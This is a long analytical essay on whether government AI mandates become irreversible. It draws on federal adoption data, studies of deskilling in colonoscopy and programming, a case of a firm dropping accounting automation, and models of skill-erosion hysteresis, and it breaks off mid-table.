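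The comparison is rough, because many of the retired uses were probably pilots or unfinished projects, and agencies may have replaced some of them with other AI tools. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) calls one retirement, of a State Department system for forecasting mass killings of civilians, more worrying than many deployments. Still, agencies can evidently drop AI projects at this stage, which is unsurprising because few have gone beyond the early steps.

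### Orders to speed up

The White House is pushing agencies to adopt AI faster. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum issued by OMB's director on April 3, 2025, told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI and appoint a chief AI officer to promote it. Large agencies had 180 days to write a public AI strategy. Agencies also had to share their custom-built AI code and models with one another, with some exceptions, which should help later agencies adopt a system faster than the first one did.

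The memorandum offers some protection against dependence. It asks agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in, which would make it easier to switch providers. For "high-impact" AI (roughly, AI that is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on people), agencies must have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly, and they must stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce the risks.

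Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, mostly by adding detail but in some cases by removing the high-impact label. The OMB guidance also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The exception is understandable, but a waiver becomes easier to justify as an agency comes to depend on a system, so the rule is likely to be weakest for the systems that are hardest to withdraw.

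By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established human fail-safe for only 37 of the 445 high-impact uses in the inventory and gave no answer for 317. Some of the blanks are legitimate because agencies have to answer only for fully deployed systems. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of these agencies have kept a workable fallback.

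### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon is missing from the inventory but has published its own numbers. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. In September 2026, he said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil at least once, but that only about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These regular users make up about one-sixth of the workforce, which is still a lot for a system that was nine months old.

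A day after that report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a much higher figure, also from a senior official. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

Some parts of the department have moved on to redesigning work. A GenAI.mil task force is streamlining workflows for units including the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). One official said staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

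The Pentagon has also retired an older tool at short notice. On June 23, 2026, its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, would move to GenAI.mil and that support for the existing application would end three days later. GAMECHANGER already used AI and its search functions were moving to the new platform, so this was closer to switching providers than to losing a human procedure. But it shows how quickly an agency can remove the system people would otherwise have gone back to.

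Other officials describe GenAI.mil as far from integrated into their jobs. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let other software call the AI directly, and it could not work inside the official's inbox. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

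This last complaint is puzzling, because Google added a tool for building agents in March (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*), and by June the CDAO counted hundreds of thousands of them. The most likely explanation is that most of these agents are customized assistants that work within the platform, whereas the official wanted agents that could act across email and other software. An agency could lose the assistants with little disruption, but agents that move work between systems would be much harder to remove because other procedures would come to depend on them.

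Computing capacity is another constraint. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference where Mazol spoke that "we don't have the capacity" to put AI into everything. The same week, Harper reported that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. Maven has far fewer users than GenAI.mil, but losing it would probably do more damage because military operations depend on it.

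### Other governments and private firms

In January 2025, Abu Dhabi announced one of the most ambitious targets for AI in government, which is to digitize and automate all government processes by 2027. South Korea's plan has no comparable numerical target. Its science ministry has set up an in-house team to build agents for administrative work, and the minister called using AI in the public sector "a matter of survival", as Global Government Forum reported. Building its own tools would make the ministry less dependent on outside companies, but might not reduce its dependence on AI.

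Most firms did not adopt AI for their main work in the first years it was available, even though they face fewer procurement rules than public agencies do. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from just under 4% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. That share has probably risen a good deal since, and the survey gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank.

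### The case that diffusion is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish invention of a capability, innovation, which turns it into useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but diffusion requires law firms to adopt the tool widely.

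Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly because people and organizations have to change how they work, and because a mistake in medicine or criminal justice can do enough harm to justify caution. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories and reorganized work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar for the software that large organizations run on. O'Reilly quotes the view that remaking this software will take decades, for reasons that have "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement".

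The federal government fits this account fairly well. Brookings describes a budget process that begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies must guess what AI will be able to do long before they can spend the money. They also struggle to hire technical staff, and their managers avoid risk. A pilot can be obsolete before the agency expands it.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) acknowledges that software engineers have adopted AI exceptionally quickly, but rejects the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI becomes capable enough. It describes knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. In this account, AI compresses execution, while the other two layers resist automation for reasons that better models alone will not overcome.

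This challenges the "faster" claim more seriously than slow adoption does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an agency could offer AI to everyone and redesign its work within a few years, yet still keep most of its people. It could then fall back on those people, provided they kept their skills.

But claims processing may be less protected than software engineering. Caseworkers spend much of their day reading evidence, checking it against rules and writing up the result, and AI shortens all of these tasks. When software becomes cheaper, firms may order more of it and keep their engineers busy, but a benefits office that settles claims more cheaply will not receive many more claims. If AI does two-thirds of every caseworker's job, the office can save money by employing fewer caseworkers, even if AI cannot do the whole job.

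Electricity spread slowly, but once owners had rebuilt their factories around electric motors, they had no practical way back to steam. Slow diffusion of AI gives governments more time to protect their fallback, but it doesn't make the end result easier to reverse.

### How many years it takes

A large agency can go from launching AI to using it regularly in less than a year, as the Pentagon did. Redesigning a major workflow probably takes another year or two. Both steps take much less time than the decade or so a statutory program takes to become entrenched, but the loss of staff may take much longer.

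In an ordinary year, roughly 6% of US federal employees leave. If the benefits office stopped hiring and lost 6% of its caseworkers a year, it would take about 11 years to lose half of them and almost 20 to shrink from 500 to 150. The earlier example, in which the office shrank to 150 in five years, therefore assumed unusually high turnover. At 15% a year, which is plausible for a stressful job with modest pay, the office would lose half its caseworkers in a little over four years and reach 150 in just over seven.

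If the minister withdrew the AI system after the office had lost half its caseworkers, and hiring and training 250 replacements took a year, about 130,000 claims would pile up. Including two years for adoption and redesign, an agency with low turnover would take about 13 years to lose half its caseworkers, which is no faster than a typical statutory program. An agency with high turnover would take about six years, and one that laid people off could take two or three.

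An AI mandate can therefore become irrevocable sooner than the ten-year benchmark, but mainly where managers cut posts or staff leave quickly. These estimates also assume that every caseworker who stays can still settle 20 claims a week without AI. If caseworkers lose that ability while still employed, the agency will have less capacity to work without AI than its staff numbers indicate.

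## Loss of the human skill needed to take work back

A caseworker who has spent five years approving an AI system's drafts may no longer be able to settle 20 claims a week without it. If the benefits office still has 250 caseworkers but each can settle only 15 claims a week unaided, the office can process 3,750 claims a week without the system, 1,250 fewer than it would expect from its headcount.

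An organization can lose the ability to work without AI in three ways. Experienced staff get worse at work they no longer practice. New staff who start out with AI never learn to do the job without it. The organization also cuts posts, discards its manuals and loses track of which steps the software was performing. These losses take different amounts of time to repair. An expert who is out of practice may recover within weeks, a newcomer needs proper training, and an empty post must be filled before any training can start.

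### The skills of former operators

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the operator now gets little practice at it. Bainbridge pointed out that this weakness did not show in early automation because the people watching it had once run the same processes by hand, and that later operators would have no chance to build those skills.

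This makes early tests of a fallback misleading. If the benefits office switches off its AI system for a week in year two and copes, the test mostly shows that staff hired before the system arrived can still do the work.

Even an office that never cuts a post will gradually lose the people who have worked without AI. Suppose it keeps 500 caseworkers by replacing everyone who leaves. After ten years, about 270 of them would have worked without AI if annual turnover were 6%, and only about 100 if it were 15%. That number falls as fast as it would if the office had stopped hiring. Keeping the posts filled still helps a great deal, because the newcomers know the rules and the databases, and the office would only have to retrain them to work without AI.

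### Two colonoscopy studies

The most direct evidence on whether experienced workers lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

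*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare unassisted procedures from before and after its introduction. They examined 1,443 unassisted procedures by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

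The detection rate of doctors with an average of 28 years' experience fell by a fifth in three months, but lost skill may not be the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 eligible procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI, so the doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, which could significantly affect detection.

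Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is below their unassisted rate before AI was introduced. Perhaps AI made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the missing detections therefore come from the five women. Because their rate started much higher, some of their drop could be regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the large falls at the clinics that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure, which matters more for patients, did not change.

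*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that comes closer to testing the withdrawal of AI. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as estimated by eye.

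| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the improvement disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the procedures. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

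For the experienced doctors, the change wasn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about two. If the two measures of detection are comparable, that nearly rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one.

The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so on days without it they may have been partly waiting for a prompt. The Norwegian doctors had lost the system entirely and had months to adjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once AI is gone. The Norwegian design is the better test of revocability, because a government that withdraws a mandate would not switch the system back on the next day. But AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case there was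 little reliance to undo.

Neither study examined anything close to five years of approving drafts. In both, the doctors still handled the camera and searched the screen in every procedure, and they had worked with AI for only months. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, classifies the Polish finding as a signal, which means it rests on a single study or a design open to confounding. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as hypothesis-generating.

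AI can be easy to remove after a short period of use. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried a detection system for three months, saw no improvement and did not keep it.

### Learning a job with AI

The evidence that newcomers learn less when AI does the work is somewhat stronger, because it includes a randomized experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a software library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

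How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may have asked better questions. Still, the pattern suggests that people can learn while using AI. But an agency rushing to clear its backlog would probably push trainees toward the fastest approach, which taught participants the least.

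The experiment lasted about an hour and measured only what people remembered right afterwards. It used GPT-4o, a chat model far weaker than current systems. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which do more of the work and leave people with fewer questions to think through.

Some potential newcomers may never be hired. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites US payroll data on people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. By June 2026 their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Official bodies are more cautious about blaming AI. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD considers the role of language models limited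 so far.

If AI causes even part of the gap, an occupation could look healthy for years because its experts are still working, even though it is training too few people to replace them. This is the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### A company that removed its accounting software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case in which a company stopped using automation, although the software was not AI in today's sense. Accountants at a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people had used a specialized program that calculated how much value fixed assets lost each year and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

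One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another had never done it without the program. Before the change, the accountants told the company which features they wanted in the new system, but they couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The company left out one function as a "luxury feature", but it was a required step in the accounts. The accountants discovered the omission only when the balance sheets did not match.

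They recovered by studying the regulations, working backwards from the old program's reports, writing manuals and taking courses. For the hardest cases, they paid the old program's vendor for advice. The accounting manager thought his staff ended up understanding the work better, but he still preferred automation because the manual work took so much time and profit margins were thin.

The case covers only one company, and the account of the removal relies mainly on three interviews. The company used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to a follow-up, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Still, the case shows a harm that the colonoscopy studies could not detect. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term "capability debris" for the human expertise that stays lost after an organization removes an AI system, and cites this case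 as support.

The accountants did not realize how much they had forgotten until the program was gone. Officials will therefore tend to underestimate F, the cost of rebuilding the fallback, if they estimate it while the AI system is still running. The accountants could at least work backwards from a program that followed written tax rules, but working out what an AI model had been doing would probably be harder.

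### Empty posts and the time to fill them

Missing staff add far more to the backlog than staff who are out of practice. Suppose all 500 caseworkers are still there but can each settle only 15 claims a week without AI, and they get back to 20 over three months. About 16,000 claims would pile up. If 400 of the 500 had never worked without AI, and each started at ten claims a week and reached 20 over six months, the backlog would be about 52,000. The office that had shrunk to 150 people faced a backlog of 182,000, even assuming it could hire and train 350 replacements within a year.

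One year is probably optimistic. In the United States, officials have generally said that new state agency examiners, who decide whether people are medically eligible for Social Security disability benefits, need about two years to become fully proficient. If the benefits office took two years to bring in its replacements at a steady pace, the backlog would reach 364,000 claims. If the 150 remaining caseworkers also spent a quarter of their time training the replacements, another 78,000 claims would go unsettled.

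Much depends on whether organizations that adopt AI cut posts. Call centers are a useful case because chatbots can already handle many of their calls, and high staff turnover lets them shrink quickly just by not hiring. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this does not prove that chatbots caused it.

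In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, employment seems to be growing instead. The country's industry association says contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The association has an interest in sounding confident, and its figure covers more than call centers. But both reports could easily be true, since companies in rich countries may be cutting their own staff and sending some of the remaining work abroad.

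A fall of 5.3% in a little under three years is about 2% a year, much slower than the 6% at which the benefits office would shrink if it just stopped hiring. Some companies may have cut far more than this global average. Even so, if one of the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking this slowly, the loss of 350 caseworkers out of 500 in five years looks like an extreme case. Revelio also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call center workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. An employer who wanted such workers back could probably find some of them.

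### Paying for practice

Organizations can slow the loss of skill if they are willing to pay for it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who hand one task to AI may turn their attention to other tasks, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the system switched off and separate records of performance with and without AI. Those records would also give an agency an estimate of how well its staff could work without AI before it had to rely on them.

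Suppose AI lets each caseworker in the benefits office settle 60 claims a week instead of 20. Working without it one week in ten would reduce the office's output by about 7%. That is a small loss, and the practice would maintain everyone's skills and teach newcomers. But a manager with a backlog would be tempted to cancel the practice weeks, and staff might use AI during them anyway. In an early pilot of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

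*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models how much practice at the work an employer would choose to pay for. Keeping people involved lowers output today, because the AI does the work better than they do, but it builds skill that the employer will need if the AI fails. Workers can take that skill to another job, which weakens the employer's incentive to offer practice if they care little about what a job teaches them. If they care a lot, offering practice helps attract them. The model assumes that employers can't compete on pay, which fits the civil service fairly well.

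In the same model, an employer with a more reliable AI is less likely to need its fallback, and so has one less reason to pay for practice. Bainbridge had similarly observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in. An agency is therefore likely to cut practice weeks just as its staff come to need them most. This probably wouldn't stop the agency from taking work back from an AI system that was bad from the start, but it could if the system worked well for ten years and then developed a serious fault.

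### Spending programs also displace alternatives

People also let alternatives decay for reasons unrelated to AI. David Beito's *From Mutual Aid to the Welfare State* (2000) estimates that about a third of adult American men belonged to a fraternal society in 1920. Many of these societies paid members when they were sick and covered their funerals. Most of that system is gone because of public programs, commercial insurance and other changes. Nobody could bring it back quickly if Congress repealed the public programs.

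A statutory program can also displace other providers quickly. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman, in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (2007), estimated that church spending on charity fell by 30% in response to the New Deal, mostly within six years. In six years, an office with 6% annual turnover would lose about the same share of its caseworkers who had ever worked without AI.

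The evidence on pensions is less clear. Martin Feldstein estimated in 1974 that Social Security had reduced private saving by 30% to 50%, but in 1982 Dean Leimer and Selig Lesnoy found a programming error in his work, and correcting it largely eliminated the effect. Private pensions spread after Social Security began, from about 15% of private-sector workers in 1940 to about 40% in 1960. But people do rely on the public pension, and replacing it would take them decades of saving, while training a disability examiner takes about two years. By this measure, the fallback for an old pension program takes much longer to rebuild than the fallback for an AI mandate.

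Surveillance programs displace less human skill than AI mandates would. Officials would have far too few people to replace Section 702 with individual court applications, but they would still know how to file them because they do so for other targets.

Spending programs and AI mandates can weaken the skills of different people. A pension program may weaken private saving, but it also creates an agency whose staff understand pensions and can tell when payments are wrong. An AI mandate can take that knowledge away from the agency. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the largest gap between the two groups was in debugging, or finding out what is wrong with code. Caseworkers with the same weakness would be slower to notice the AI system's mistakes. The office would then underestimate K, the harm of keeping the system, as well as F, and might not realize it had a reason to withdraw.

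## A model of why returning is harder than adopting

People who have lost a skill can end up keeping an AI system that they would reject if they still had the skill. Suppose a system gets worse until a caseworker can settle only 12 claims a week with it. Someone who can still settle 20 unaided would not adopt it, but a colleague who has relied on AI for years and can now settle only five unaided would keep it. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause is reversed.

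*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models how hysteresis could trap a whole population of people who copy one another. The model's return threshold is how far the benefit of AI must fall before people who rely on it go back to working without it.

### Skill, pay and imitation

Each person in the model does a task either unaided or with AI. Unaided work pays s, the person's own skill, which runs from 0 to 1 for an expert. AI-assisted work pays b, which is the same for everyone however skilled they are. Skill grows with practice and decays with AI use:

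ds/dt = λ(1 − s) while working unaided

ds/dt = −λs while using AI

Here λ is the speed at which skill changes. Every so often, each person looks at how a randomly chosen peer works and what the peer earns. If the peer uses the other method, the person may switch to it, and the more the peer earns, the more likely this is. People do not work out what they themselves would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert therefore gives up b and has only their own eroded skill to rely on.

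Lambiotte suggests thinking of people as reconsidering about once a week, with skills taking about five weeks to adapt (λ = 0.2 per week). An expert who uses AI for ten weeks and then practices for ten weeks would go through these levels:

| Week | Since the previous row | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | 1.00 |
| 5 | AI use | 0.37 |
| 10 | AI use | 0.14 |
| 15 | Practice | 0.68 |
| 20 | Practice | 0.88 |

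If AI-assisted work yields 0.6, then for almost four weeks this person gets less from practicing than from using AI. After that they get more from practicing, but they have several chances to give up before then.

### Why the two thresholds differ

The model starts with a population of experts who each earn 1. The first person to try AI earns b, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1. That person's skill soon decays, but this doesn't discourage others from adopting AI, because it doesn't change what an AI user earns.

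Returning starts from a population in which everyone uses AI and has lost their skill. Someone who tries working unaided, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns almost nothing at first. As the holdout's skill grows, others become more likely to copy them, but the holdout may go back to AI before anyone does. Anyone who copies them also starts with almost no skill. Unaided work spreads only if each holdout recruits more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b.

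The return threshold depends on ρ, the ratio of the speed of skill change to the speed at which people switch. At ρ = 0.4, the value in the weekly example, the threshold is 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, ρ is 0.8 and the threshold rises to 0.49. When earnings only slightly influence whom people copy, the formula simplifies to ρ/(1 + ρ), which gives lower thresholds of 0.29 and 0.44. If skill never eroded, the thresholds for adopting and abandoning AI would both be b = 1.

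When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts stays expert, while a population of AI users stays dependent. At b = 0.6, the model's equations imply that only about 6% of holdouts who start from zero last the four and a half weeks they need to reach a skill of 0.6. Each holdout recruits about 0.57 others on average, so unaided work dies out. At b = 0.2, each recruits about 1.3 others, so unaided work spreads. In Lambiotte's simulations of 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a return to unaided work disappeared as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34, as the theory predicts.

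In the revocation condition, a fall in b counts as a rise in K, the harm of keeping the AI. While AI keeps improving, nobody has much reason to go back, so the return threshold hardly matters. It would matter after a serious setback, such as a steep price rise or the discovery that a system had been making harmful errors.

### Relearning and forgetting do different things

The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill. How fast they forget it does not matter, because once a population has relied on AI for long enough, everyone has lost the skill, whether that took a month or a decade.

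Forgetting matters earlier, while some people still work unaided. At b = 0.6, with skill relearned and lost at the same speed, the tipping point is at 59% adoption. If adoption is higher than this and skills have had time to adjust, the population goes on to full dependence. The tipping point drops to 48% if skill erodes twice as fast, and rises to 71% if it erodes half as fast. Some of the people working unaided have recently stopped using AI. When skill erodes faster, they return with less of it, so unaided work looks less attractive to everyone else.

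The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Suppose 70% of a population uses AI, and 60% of the whole population are experts while the other 40% have no skill. By Lambiotte's estimate of the boundary between the two outcomes, this population returns to unaided work if all of the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts, but everyone ends up using AI if those shares are 40% and 69%. A unit of skill held by a non-user counts for about three times as much as one held by an AI user, whose skill erodes for as long as they use AI.

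For a benefits office, this suggests keeping a team that works entirely without AI. That team would do more to preserve the office's ability to go back than the same amount of skill spread among caseworkers who use AI every day.

### How long a temporary advantage must last

A period of low prices or unusually good performance could lock a population in even if the advantage later disappeared. Lambiotte tested this by temporarily raising b from 0.6 to 1.2. The simulated people ignored their peers and chose at random 2% of the time, so there was always someone to copy. None of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent after a 15-week advantage, but 30% did after 16 weeks and all did after 17.

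The critical period was therefore about four months. It rose to 37 weeks when skill eroded a quarter as fast and fell to 11 weeks when it eroded four times as fast. When people chose at random only 0.5% of the time, it was about 24 weeks, because AI use had fewer people to spread from.

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, roughly checks the speed of erosion by fitting a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using. He found a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. Erosion at the cognitive rate is about half as fast as in Lambiotte's main example and would put the critical period at 21 weeks. In Krakauer's own model, hysteresis occurs even in a single person. A well-trained user loses their competence once a tool is available about 87% of the time, and regains it only if availability drops to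 about 38%.

Time in the model is measured in occasions on which people reconsider, so the figure of four or five months comes entirely from assuming that they do so once a week. A public body that reconsidered once a year, and whose capacity took five years to adapt, would need an advantage lasting 16 years. The result therefore doesn't settle whether AI mandates would become irrevocable faster than statutory programs, which take about ten years to become entrenched.

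### When rebuilding itself gets harder

In Lambiotte's model, people with no skill learn fastest, because skill s grows in proportion to 1 − s. This is plausible for someone out of practice who has colleagues and manuals to help, but less plausible for an organization that has also lost its instructors.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes the opposite assumption, that rebuilding has increasing returns. The model tracks adaptive capacity, z, which is the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and change routines. People maintain it through exploration, e, meaning that they search for answers, test them and correct mistakes themselves. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the equation is

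dz/dt = 4e·z²(1 − z) − (1 − e)z

and e = 0.85 − 0.6a, where a is the intensity of AI use from 0 to 1. The z² term means that an organization with little capacity gets very little from an hour of exploration, since it lacks the mentors and institutional memory that would make the hour useful.

Once a passes about 0.583, no level of capacity can sustain itself and z falls towards zero. If the organization then withdraws the AI, returning a to zero, it recovers to 95% of full capacity as long as it still has more than about 5%. Below that, its capacity keeps declining.

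Suppose an organization starts at 95% capacity and uses AI at full intensity. One unit of time is how long an organization that did no exploring would take to lose 63% of its capacity. If the organization withdraws the AI after three units, it still has almost 20% and recovers. After six units it has about 2%, and it would need retraining or apprenticeships to lift it back over the threshold. This is a much harsher kind of irreversibility than Lambiotte's, because even someone determined to work without AI could not recover through practice alone.

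Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that people need some existing skill to learn more. They fitted their model's forgetting rate to results from education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation, with one observation for each, which is enough to set the rate but not to test the model. The colonoscopy observation is the disputed Polish result. They report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that comparison mixes rates per session, per week and per month. In monthly terms, their rate for colonoscopy is more than 40 times their rate for aviation, so the estimates give little guidance about caseworkers.

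The Finnish accountants relearned their work after losing their specialized software. This is a small piece of evidence against the harsher models, although the accountants had the help of written rules.

Battu's result also depends on how people use the AI. A system can increase exploration if it asks users for their own diagnosis before offering one, or suggests competing explanations for them to test. The effect then reverses, and more AI use raises capacity and lowers the minimum level from which an organization can recover.

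Lambiotte finds a weaker effect in the same direction. When AI-assisted work also benefits skilled users more, the range of b in which a population can get stuck shrinks, from 0.24 to 0.05 in one version of the model. A tool that only slows forgetting does not change the return threshold, but its advantage has to last longer to lock people in.

### If someone can order a return

The main limitation of Lambiotte's model as a guide to AI mandates is that nobody in it can order a return. The agents are identical individuals who imitate one another, and a population of AI users gets stuck because each person who tries to leave gives up too soon. A minister could order everyone to stop using AI. At b = 0.6 and λ = 0.2 per week, a workforce with no skill left would then produce less than it did with AI for about four and a half weeks. By week 11 it would have made up the lost output, and it would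 be better off from then on.

A separate model suggests that commitment makes a large difference. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, find that lock-in weakens as people stick with their choices for longer, because those who work unaided have time to become good at it. They give a way to estimate ρ from data:

ρ = 0.69 × (how long a choice lasts) / (half-life of an unpracticed skill)

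If a choice lasts five years and skill has a half-life of 48 days, ρ is about 26. The simple formula then gives a return threshold of 0.96, which is almost no hysteresis. This assumes that people relearn as fast as they forget and are still employed.

In Frigerio and colleagues' model, AI-assisted work also loses value as more of it looks alike, which limits AI use. This effect would be weak in claims processing, where similar decisions on similar claims are usually desirable.

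Having someone in charge does not guarantee a good decision either. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who fully foresees skill erosion but may still choose enough AI to lower long-run output, because the gains come first. In one numerical example, a worker planning a ten-year career would set AI use at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a manager who expects to stay three years would set it at 0.26. The worker's skill settles at 0.86 of its potential under their own choice and 0.75 under the manager's. A minister who expects to leave office before the skill is missed has much the same incentive as the manager.

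These thresholds are not forecasts, because Lambiotte did not estimate the model's parameters from data and Battu describes his numbers as illustrative. The models are more useful for identifying which quantities to measure. Of these, agencies are least likely to know the speed of relearning.

### An illustration: one AI mandate and one statutory program

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose an AI mandate and a statutory program each develop a fault, and keeping either one would do 100 units of harm (K). The harm from revoking the statutory program rises by 10 units a year as people come to rely on it, and reaches 100 in year ten, in line with the benchmark for real programs.

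The AI mandate's revocation cost depends on how many caseworkers have left since the office stopped hiring. In the benefits office, each missing caseworker adds 520 delayed claims if replacements arrive at a steady pace over a year, so the cost is proportional to the number missing. Suppose it would be 150 units if everyone had left, and that it doubles if rebuilding the staff takes twice as long. The AI mandate then becomes irrevocable after this many years:

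| Time to rebuild the staff | 6% leave each year | 15% leave each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | Never | Never |
| One year | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| Two years | 6.6 | 2.5 |

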